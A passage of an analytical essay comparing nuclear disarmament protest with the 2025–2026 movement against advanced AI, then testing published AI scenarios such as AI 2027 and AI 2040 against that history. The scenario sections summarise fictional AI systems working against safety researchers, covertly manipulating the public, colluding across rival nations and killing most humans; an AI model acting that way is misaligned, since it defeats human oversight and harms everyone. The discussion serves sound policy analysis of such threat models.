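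Heaney warns that his results show association, not cause. He was also the only person coding the platforms in this draft, and his search terms would have picked up protests against nuclear power stations. Coverage jumped in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. Heaney attributes the jump to other events, but protests against nuclear power may help explain it. Platforms are only statements of intent, so the study cannot show that protest changed anything a president did.

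### Why hawks find treaties easier to ratify

Nixon and Reagan, two presidents with hawkish reputations, won Senate approval for their treaties by 88 votes to 2 and 93 votes to 5. Kreps and colleagues explain such margins with a model of what a treaty tells senators about the president who signed it. Each politician values a level of military spending at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of the country's resources spent on the military and *f* is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival, and *g* is how much the politician cares about that benefit. Hawks have a high *g*.

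Under this formula, the politician's preferred spending is √(*g* × *f*) − *f*. Suppose the country spends 15 per cent of its resources on the military and the rival spends 10 per cent. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would prefer to spend 10 per cent, and so would cut spending even if the rival cut nothing. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would prefer to spend 20 per cent, and would agree to cuts only if he expected the rival to make them too. Senators can therefore infer from a hawk's signature on a treaty, but not from a dove's, that he trusts the other side to comply.

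A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the support of a hawkish senator who knows the subject. But that senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium. In 1972 Nixon promised submarines and bombers to satisfy the military, but he wanted them anyway. In 1979 Jimmy Carter needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, who asked for defence spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent in real terms when Carter had planned 3 per cent. Carter offered about 4 per cent that December, and Kreps and colleagues think SALT II could still have passed until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

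They find the same contrast after the Cold War. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on strategic weapons passed by 94 votes to 0. Barack Obama's New START had similar terms but passed by only 71 to 26, after he agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

The model leaves out voters, so it cannot show whether protest raises or lowers the premium. Kreps and colleagues justify the omission with a December 2010 poll in which 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. Their evidence on bargaining comes from only four treaties, and the overall rate of ratification does not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic presidents. Still, the argument suggests that a peace movement is limited in what it can do at this stage, because doubtful senators want reassurance from someone known to distrust the other side, and peace activists are badly placed to give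 it. In 1963 that reassurance came from the Joint Chiefs and from Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, applies similar reasoning to both sides of a rivalry. A democratic leader has to persuade voters, who trust a hawk to make peace only when it is safe. An autocrat needs far less public support, so a dove can act on his own wish for peace. The best pairing is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. But Goldfien tests the theory on these two pairs, both of which made peace, so he cannot show how often such pairs fail. If he is right, the freeze campaign's supporters voted in 1984 against the candidate better placed to get a treaty ratified.

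### How firm public support is

Polls often show large majorities for disarmament, but these majorities may shrink once a government argues against it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this with the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. They surveyed a national sample of 1,219 Americans and showed people official arguments against the treaty or cues about what other groups thought of it. Both reduced support for the treaty, and the most effective messages were official arguments that it would harm security or was a flawed institution. People's opposition to nuclear weapons themselves hardly changed.

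Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the data and reproduced the main result. They also found that security arguments had more effect on women and institutional arguments more on men.

A survey experiment like this cannot show how long the effect lasts or what happens when people hear campaigners and officials argue for months, and it does not measure the effect of protest. But the result resembles the close vote on the freeze in California, where support after a hard-fought campaign was far below the level in national polls. A movement that relies on early polls may overestimate how many people will stay on its side.

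### Conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in the cases, but the evidence for them varies in strength.

- A rival willing to agree is well supported as a condition for treaties between rivals. The 1932 conference failed without one, and the treaties of 1963 and 1987 came soon after Moscow changed its position. The condition does not apply when willing governments can usefully go ahead alone, as they did with landmines.
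- Allies inside government are well supported as a requirement, since every movement that influenced a decision had some. They are not enough, because the 1932 petitioners and the freeze campaign also had powerful allies.
- A harm that people can picture is well supported as a reason for protest, but only weakly as a reason for agreement. Contaminated milk, warheads in the suburbs and amputated legs all drew people in. Yet the largest marches, in the early 1980s, were against a war that had not happened.
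- A concrete demand has weak support. Wittner recommends a common goal with achievable first steps, and the test ban and landmine campaigns both had a clear goal. So did the freeze, which neither government adopted. A clear demand probably does more to recruit supporters than to bring about a treaty.
- An open negotiating channel also has weak support. Talks in Geneva made it easier for Eisenhower to stop testing in 1958. But the 1932 conference was an open channel too, and the landmine campaign succeeded only after governments left the existing talks. Governments that want an agreement can usually find somewhere to negotiate it.

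David Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, begins his list of principles with mass participation. The cases support this only weakly. Large protests helped frighten Reagan's strategists and NATO governments, but the landmine campaign achieved more than the 1932 petitioners did, with far fewer people. The size of a movement seems to matter most when leaders fear losing votes or allies, and much less when campaigners try to persuade officials with evidence.

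Seven campaigns are too few to separate the effects of these conditions reliably. The successful movements usually had several at once, and the cases are mostly ones historians already considered important.

### Partial agreements and the arms race

Meyer argues that arms control has helped protect the arms race from political movements, because leaders can say, often credibly, that they are already pursuing what the protesters want. His main example is the increase in testing after the 1963 treaty.

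Kreps and colleagues identify a second way a partial agreement can keep an arms race going. If a president has to win votes by supporting weapons the treaty does not cover, the deal limits one part of the arsenal and enlarges another. Kennedy accepted a vigorous programme of underground tests in 1963, and Obama accepted modernisation in 2010. The public sees the limit but may give the concession little attention, and by then the movement has often shrunk too much to fight the new programme.

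Movements can still have good reason to accept partial agreements. A complete test ban was not available in 1963, and the partial ban protected people from fallout. Governments took another 33 years to agree on the text of a complete ban. The partial ban may have delayed that agreement by removing most of the public pressure for it, although the pressure might have faded anyway.

Partial steps can also lead to larger ones. Meyer thinks the limited return to arms control under Reagan gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms, which led to much deeper cuts than the freeze campaign had asked for. The landmine campaigners refused to compromise and got a complete ban, but the United States did not join it.

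## Public opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026

Public protest against AI grew quickly in 2026, but from a very small base. PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, drew about 1,000 people to its largest rally, roughly a thousandth of the crowd at the 1982 nuclear disarmament rally in Central Park. The campaigners have allies in Congress and inside the AI companies, and most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower development. But many opponents of AI are worried about jobs, copyright or a data centre planned near their homes, and are not asking for a treaty.

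### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems. Its first British protest, in 2023, took place outside the London office of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Two people came, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

Support surged in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. There had also been news of AI agents hacking companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days.

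Dissenting experts had turned to the public, which fits Meyer's account of how movements grow. Their warnings came before the movement and brought in many of its supporters, so any later claim that the movement changed the experts' minds is harder to support.

Few of the new supporters have marched so far. The table gives reported attendance at protests in 2026.

| Date | Protest | Reported attendance |
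|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March past AI companies' offices, London | About 300 at its peak |
| March | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| 17 September | Rally outside a technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office; no national total |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
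| 5 December | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds |
| 5 December | Pause AI Sverige demonstration, Stockholm | Several hundred |

These figures are rough. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people for the February march, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at about 300 and reported the organisers' count of 500 for the whole day. The figure for 21 November comes from a trade press report, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), which adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) takes the Stockholm figure from other Swedish media. Even if actual turnout were double every count, the protests would still be far smaller than those that worried Reagan's strategists.

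The walkout on 20 October spread more widely than the other protests, but the crowd at OpenAI, one of the targeted companies, was no larger than the crowd that marched to the Y-12 weapons plant in 2023. A walkout in 50 places can still reach many local newspapers and members of Congress.

### A pause, a treaty or better rules

The groups agree that AI development should slow down, but they disagree about why and about who should slow it.

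PauseAI wants a moratorium on advanced AI until the technology is under democratic control and has safety measures that outsiders can verify. In February it asked the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. It combines street protest with lobbying. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, 63 British politicians signed an open letter it organised, and the British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI gathering that the EU could extend its code of practice for AI to systems that companies use only internally. This matters because a company could use a dangerous system for its own research without selling it.

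Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing development of the most capable models if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined its July march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march with a vague message that AI is bad.

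Like Forsberg's freeze, this demand is mutual, so critics cannot easily say it would let a rival take the lead. A company risks little by agreeing, since it would have to stop only if all the others did. But a single refusal, by a Chinese laboratory for example, would free the others from their commitment. The word "credibly" also doesn't specify how the companies would check on one another.

Other groups mainly want domestic regulation. Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The group wants a freeze on rapid AI development while the public and Congress set rules, and its immediate aim is federal legislation. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about water, data centres and the power of technology companies.

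Pull The Plug, a British group, organised the London march of 5 December with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objects to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train AI models and the environmental damage from data centres. It asks the British government for regulation and democratic oversight, but does not mention a treaty. The marchers went to Downing Street, the prime minister's office, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and some carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

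IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) reports that artists have organised separately over copyright, jobs and creative control. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* includes housing campaigners and schoolchildren among AI's opponents. Parents' groups have focused on chatbots that talk to children about suicide or sex, and want age limits and legal liability for the companies.

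At the February march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, described this variety as a strength because people with such different concerns had all decided that AI should slow down. It does make a larger coalition possible, but governments could satisfy many of its members without limiting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A copyright settlement would give artists much of what they want, and a company can satisfy local opponents of a data centre by moving it. The 1963 treaty similarly divided the movement against nuclear testing by satisfying some of its members.

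### Local opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres has produced the clearest results so far. These buildings hold the computers that train and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and many need large amounts of water for cooling. Neighbours also object to noise, lost farmland and the prospect of higher electricity bills.

Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 American activist groups in 24 states in its first report, published in 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the following three months. These totals include the full announced value of each project, even if it was only delayed, so they overstate what the companies lost.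 Of the elected officials who publicly opposed a project, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent Democrats.

Some of these projects moved or changed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a design that needed much less water. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another one nearby. The Army's missile programme likewise continued after its bases were moved out of the suburbs in 1969.

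The opposition has since become more national. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres. A lasting moratorium would slow AI development in the United States, because companies need more computing power to train larger models. However, companies could build data centres abroad, and most people who oppose a local data centre have expressed no view on an agreement with China.

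Opposition to data centres may nevertheless be the movement's best way to apply electoral pressure, because people who would never march over extinction may still vote over their electricity bills. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue.

### What Americans want and what they vote on

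In polls, most Americans favour caution on AI. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, asked 2,000 adults about AI that surpasses people. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop it, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured the fastest possible development.

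The wording of the questions probably raised both majorities. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and neither question mentioned that China might go ahead while the United States waited. The 1957 and 1958 polls on nuclear testing show how much that kind of possibility can affect people's answers.

Very few people name AI when pollsters ask an open question about the country's problems. In Gallup's regular *Most Important Problem* survey, the closest category is the advancement of computers and technology. It received less than half a per cent of answers in May and June 2026, and 1 per cent in August and September, or roughly ten people in a typical sample of about 1,000 adults. In the surveys Boyer cites, nearly two thirds of Americans named nuclear war in 1959.

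The Gallup table probably understates concern about AI, because Gallup has no separate category for AI and somebody who fears losing a job to it may answer "unemployment" or "the economy". *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. But if voters think of the problem as unemployment, politicians can respond with retraining or benefits and leave AI development alone.

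The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress, gave little sign that AI had become a leading issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities shortly before the vote. The campaign against AI is therefore in a weaker position than the nuclear freeze was in 1982. Both had large majorities in national polls, but the freeze was also on the ballot in ten states and worried the White House.

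### Allies in Congress and the companies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, along with Prince Harry, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would detect a violation.

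In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI systems able to do AI research with little human help could make progress too fast for people to control. Like the scientists who advised Eisenhower and Kennedy, the signatories are hard for officials to dismiss as uninformed, but most of them depend for their income on the companies they want the government to restrain, which those scientists did not.

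Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require the leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

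Critics attacked Amodei's plan from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Expensive testing requirements could protect large companies from smaller competitors, though the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Campaigners also have reason to be cautious, because a moderate law could weaken the demand for a pause, much as Reagan kept the nuclear freeze from becoming policy partly by offering talks of his own.

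Some members of Congress want to go much further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers had to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the definition of precursors would criminalise AI systems already in use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The Democratic victory gives such bills a better chance of a hearing, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto requires two thirds of both chambers.

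### The charge that the alarm is manufactured

Some conservatives think organisers and AI companies have created the fear of AI. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the blog Legal Insurrection, Leslie Eastman (2026) mocks protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington, and puts the word "protests" in quotation marks.

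The charge is partly fair. Professional campaigners founded Irreplaceable and coordinated its walkout. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes a rally of two dozen people, which is not evidence of a popular uprising. But every large arms control movement had organisers, and organisation does not show that the concern is false. PauseAI UK's budget is far too small to have produced the majorities in national polls, and some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who build the technology. It is fairer to say that the campaigners have organised a small share of the people who were already concerned, much as the freeze campaign did in 1981.

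### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement to stop the development of superintelligence would need the consent of the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models. Stop the AI Race and the French group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy, to ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for a deal to end the AI race. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, organisers planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. They chose the date because Trump was due to travel to China on 18 November for a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, where he was to meet Xi.

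The American and Chinese governments opened an official channel on AI in May 2024, when delegations met in Geneva to discuss the technology's risks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification. It covered only one military use, which neither government had wanted to automate, and did not limit how capable either country's AI could become.

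## How AI scenarios use public backlash, and whether history supports it

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fell far short of a treaty limiting AI. Several writers have tried to imagine how such a treaty could come about by writing AI scenarios, which are published stories, with dates, about how the technology and its politics could unfold. Some of the best-known scenarios include a public backlash, a sudden rise in hostility to AI that changes what governments do.

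In these scenarios, public backlash pushes the American government to supervise an AI company, or makes AI the main issue in an election, but the agreement with China mostly has other causes.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. By September 2027, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI system that does AI research better than people can. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and want to stop using it, but its leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

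In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and safety researchers. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. Twenty per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, putting it at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. In September 2026 the closest category in Gallup's real survey was at 1 per cent, so concern would have to grow about twentyfold in 13 months.

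Within the month, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee on which government officials help manage OpenBrain, and tells the public that the company is now under control. It acts only partly in response to the backlash. Officials were nervous about the speed of progress before the leak, and they also fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They consider replacing its chief executive but back off when the company's employees protest.

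The safety researchers then ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Less worried colleagues reply that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. At the height of the backlash, nobody on the committee is seriously planning an agreement with China.

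### How the two endings reach a deal

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6 to 4 to slow down, because of "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears. The outcomes differ by two votes out of ten, and public pressure can plausibly change a decision that close, especially when the members are already frightened.

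In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a treaty to pause AI. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that he should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. By December the economy is booming, people have impressive new apps, and the public has become optimistic. The two countries do make a deal in 2029, but the public has no part in it. Their AI systems propose the deal and use it to combine forces against humans. In 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone.

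The president's refusal is less realistic than it may look. When Khrushchev halted nuclear testing in 1958, he put pressure on Washington to stop too, and Eisenhower's science advisers treated the American lead as a reason to stop. But nobody then expected a few more months of testing to win the Cold War, whereas OpenBrain's leaders think they are close to a decisive victory. If a president believed that, public support for talks might well not be enough.

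The slowdown ending gives the public a larger part, though not at first. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown, and both governments have been working on ways to verify one. They do nothing, because neither wants to be seen as giving in or trusts the other to comply. In February 2028 the president decides to try to defeat China instead. By March most voters want AI development to stop, and all the candidates promise some mixture of winning the race and staying safe.

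The two governments agree in July 2028, after their AI systems have negotiated the terms. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the governments accept because public opinion favours an agreement, the pace of progress has made people uneasy, and the AI systems make a convincing case that each side can verify the deal. By September the vice president, who had been trailing badly in the presidential race, leads by five points.

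In this story, public opinion makes it easier to accept a deal that somebody else designed. Knopf describes a similar role for a treaty's supporters at ratification, but the story has no ratification. The two countries start replacing their computer chips in August without a vote in the Senate, which took seven weeks to approve the 1963 test ban.

AI also partly shapes public opinion in this ending. In May 2028 the public gets access to a superhuman system secretly instructed to make people feel better about AI. Reagan's White House had to fight the nuclear freeze with speeches and television appearances. A government that could talk privately to every voter, through a system more persuasive than any person, might calm a backlash without conceding anything.

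### *AI 2040* and the president's choice

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published a second scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, says the group calls its proposal Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the plan is, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

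Under the deal, both countries would stop using AI to improve AI at runaway speed, publish their research methods and let other companies and countries catch up. Each would have to know where the other's chips were. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects inspectors to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres and sales records can help trace the rest. The two governments would move these chips to sites that each could inspect. Each would also be able to destroy the data centres the other built after the deal, so neither could gain by building up computing power and then breaking the deal.

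Voters help to make AI a presidential issue in this scenario. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest topic of the 2028 election. The candidates have five plans to consider:

- Plan A, a verified slowdown with China.
- Plan B, a contest with China led by an American coalition.
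- Plan C, strong safety rules that use up the American lead.
- Plan D, a race with light regulation.
- Plan S, a worldwide shutdown.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that the government adopts one of the plans in 2029. Voters alarmed about AI could support almost any of them, which makes bold action possible but leaves the president to choose between an agreement with China and a contest against it.

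In Alexander's account, the government is persuaded to act by alarming events, which he calls "Mythos moments" after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that alarmed the US government in 2026. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" then proposes the deal and China accepts. Alexander acknowledges that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The scenario is therefore an argument about what a wise president should do, and offers little evidence that protest would produce one.

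Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect Plan A to happen. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours, puts their odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman, a critic of the plan, reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent. The first range may be higher because it includes similar deals. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

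Friedman also reports the authors' estimate that an agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the higher range, this puts the chance that a deal both happens and lasts a decade in good order between

0.05 × 0.52 and 0.20 × 0.52,

or roughly 3 to 10 per cent. With the lower range it is 2 to 8 per cent. Kokotajlo still prefers the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, although he gives it about a 15 per cent chance of ending in total catastrophe even if governments follow it.

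### Protests that come too late

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In an ending called "Decentralised Mayhem", an American company builds safeguards against misuse into a powerful model and lets anyone download it. In December 2027 a research group removes the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. People protest in major capitals, but nobody can recall the model because it is already on the internet.

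In the first half of 2028, the United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than about five times the computing power used for GPT-4. Of these stories, this one comes closest to an international agreement that follows protest. The governments act in parallel, as the nuclear powers did when they stopped testing in 1958, and Özcan and colleagues mention no treaty or inspections. The worsening cyberattacks are probably a bigger cause than protest, because they give each government its own reason to act. A global AI summit held around the same time attracts mostly Western countries.

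The scenario depends on a real difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Fallout began to decline when the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, but a ban on publishing models does nothing about copies people already have. A movement that grows only after a disaster may therefore be too late to stop the harm that provoked it.

### Months in fiction, years in history

The table compares the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* with four real cases. Each begins with either an event that set off protest or the launch of the campaign.

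| Case | Start | Early government response | Agreement | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (fiction) | Leak, October 2027 | Oversight Committee, October 2027 | July 2028 | 9 months |
| Test ban | Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954 | Offer to suspend tests, 22 August 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Missile defence sites | Drilling near Chicago, November 1968 | Work halted, 6 February 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 years 6 months |
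| European missiles | Large rallies, autumn 1981 | Zero option, 18 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | About 6 years |
| Landmines | Campaign launch, October 1992 | Belgian ban, March 1995 | 3 December 1997 | 5 years 2 months |

The real agreements took about 5 to 13 times as long as the fictional one, so a treaty within nine months would be much faster than anything these movements achieved. The early responses are closer to the fictional timeline. Two of the four real ones came within about three months, so a new oversight committee within a month of a major leak is believable.

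The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect, because opposition to AI would predate the leak. PauseAI held its first British protest in 2023, so by July 2028 the real movement would be about five years old, as the landmine campaign was when governments signed the Ottawa Treaty. The leak might then give leaders a new reason to take up a proposal that campaigners had already made familiar, as the missile crisis did in 1962.

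Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the speed to superhuman AI systems, which negotiate the treaty, design the means of verification and supervise the factories that make the new chips. If such systems existed, the pace of Cold War diplomacy would be a poor guide. But the speed would then be due to AI and have little to do with the backlash. People would still need time to organise, hold elections and decide whether to trust a foreign government. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo similarly expects social change in the 2030s to lag behind technology because people will go on thinking at their usual speed.

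### What an angry public would ask for

The public in the slowdown ending has no common demand. Some people want to shut AI down, some want to race faster, some want the government to rescue them, and some blame the government. Congress responds with payments to workers who have lost their jobs, like those it sent during the Covid pandemic.

This is one of the more realistic parts of the story, since real opponents of AI already want different things. A payment helps people who fear losing their income, but it doesn't stop a dangerous system. A clearer demand would make it harder for politicians to satisfy people with something else, though it would not guarantee a treaty, as the nuclear freeze campaign showed.

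Anger at AI companies could also lead to a government takeover. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, so they would not naturally respond to public alarm by proposing a deal with Beijing. The commenter thinks that if candidates compete to sound tough on AI, a promise to take over the companies would beat a complicated international agreement.

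Something similar happens in the slowdown ending. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him emergency powers over industry, to close the AI projects of five competing companies and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The government gains control and continues the race against China. Voters who wanted someone to rein in the companies might count this as a success, but it does little for those who wanted AI to slow down.

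Protest could even obstruct a deal with China. Under Plan A, China might build data centres in Canada and the United States might build them in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if it was chosen as an easy target. Mowshowitz thinks they would accept if the economic benefits were large enough.

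The missile defence protests give some support to both, since the suburbs rejected the bases while most people near the North Dakota site welcomed the jobs. But a data centre needs few workers once it is running, so Canada would probably want something else in return.

### Washington's consent and Beijing's

In the Cold War cases, American protesters could press Washington but not Moscow, and agreements often had to wait until Moscow was ready. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China is behind, fears for its security and, in both endings, asks for a slowdown. The American president is therefore the main obstacle in the race ending and one of two obstacles in the slowdown ending. If that were true, protesters in the United States would be pressing a government that was blocking an agreement, and their protests could matter more than they did in 1963 or 1987.

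Alexander expects China to accept Plan A because an enforced tie is better than losing. China would also gain access to American research methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession. He suggests that the United States could keep its advantage in computing power in return.

Friedman thinks the bargain would fail over these terms. The concessions that attract Beijing are those most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. The 1932 disarmament conference failed over a similar problem, because no terms satisfied both France and Germany.

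The Chinese public has almost no part in these decisions. In *AI 2027*, Chinese safety researchers persuade the General Secretary that AI could escape control. Persuasion by insiders is a more likely route than street protest. The Semipalatinsk campaign depended on Gorbachev's decision to tolerate criticism, and a few Soviet scientists could advise him directly. Chinese citizens do protest in the slowdown ending, around 2030, but the resulting coup comes long after the treaty, and AI systems have planned it for years.

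Foreign involvement could discredit the American movement. In *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts help spread the backlash. In reality, this would give the companies an easy reply to their critics. Reagan accused the freeze campaign of foreign involvement on weak evidence. A successful American movement could also make China less willing to bargain. It might wait for American voters to slow American companies, much as Moscow probably waited for Western protesters to stop NATO's missiles.

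Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours. His main reason is that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Protest is better suited to promoting this plan than a treaty, because American voters can influence American law. But if he is wrong about China's dependence, regulating first would shrink the American lead and give China less reason to agree.

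In the interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to nuclear treaties and, more closely, to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff worked together while still spying on each other. He does not mention protest among his historical parallels. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust, but the Americans and Soviets had a common enemy. Under Plan A, a shared fear of AI would have to take that enemy's place.

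### Why AI might be different

Chris McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although voters barely mention it now. He argues that AI's effects on the economy and national security will arrive much sooner than most people think. People had to imagine nuclear war, but a person who loses a job to AI knows it at once. AI companies also have famous leaders and offices where people can protest.

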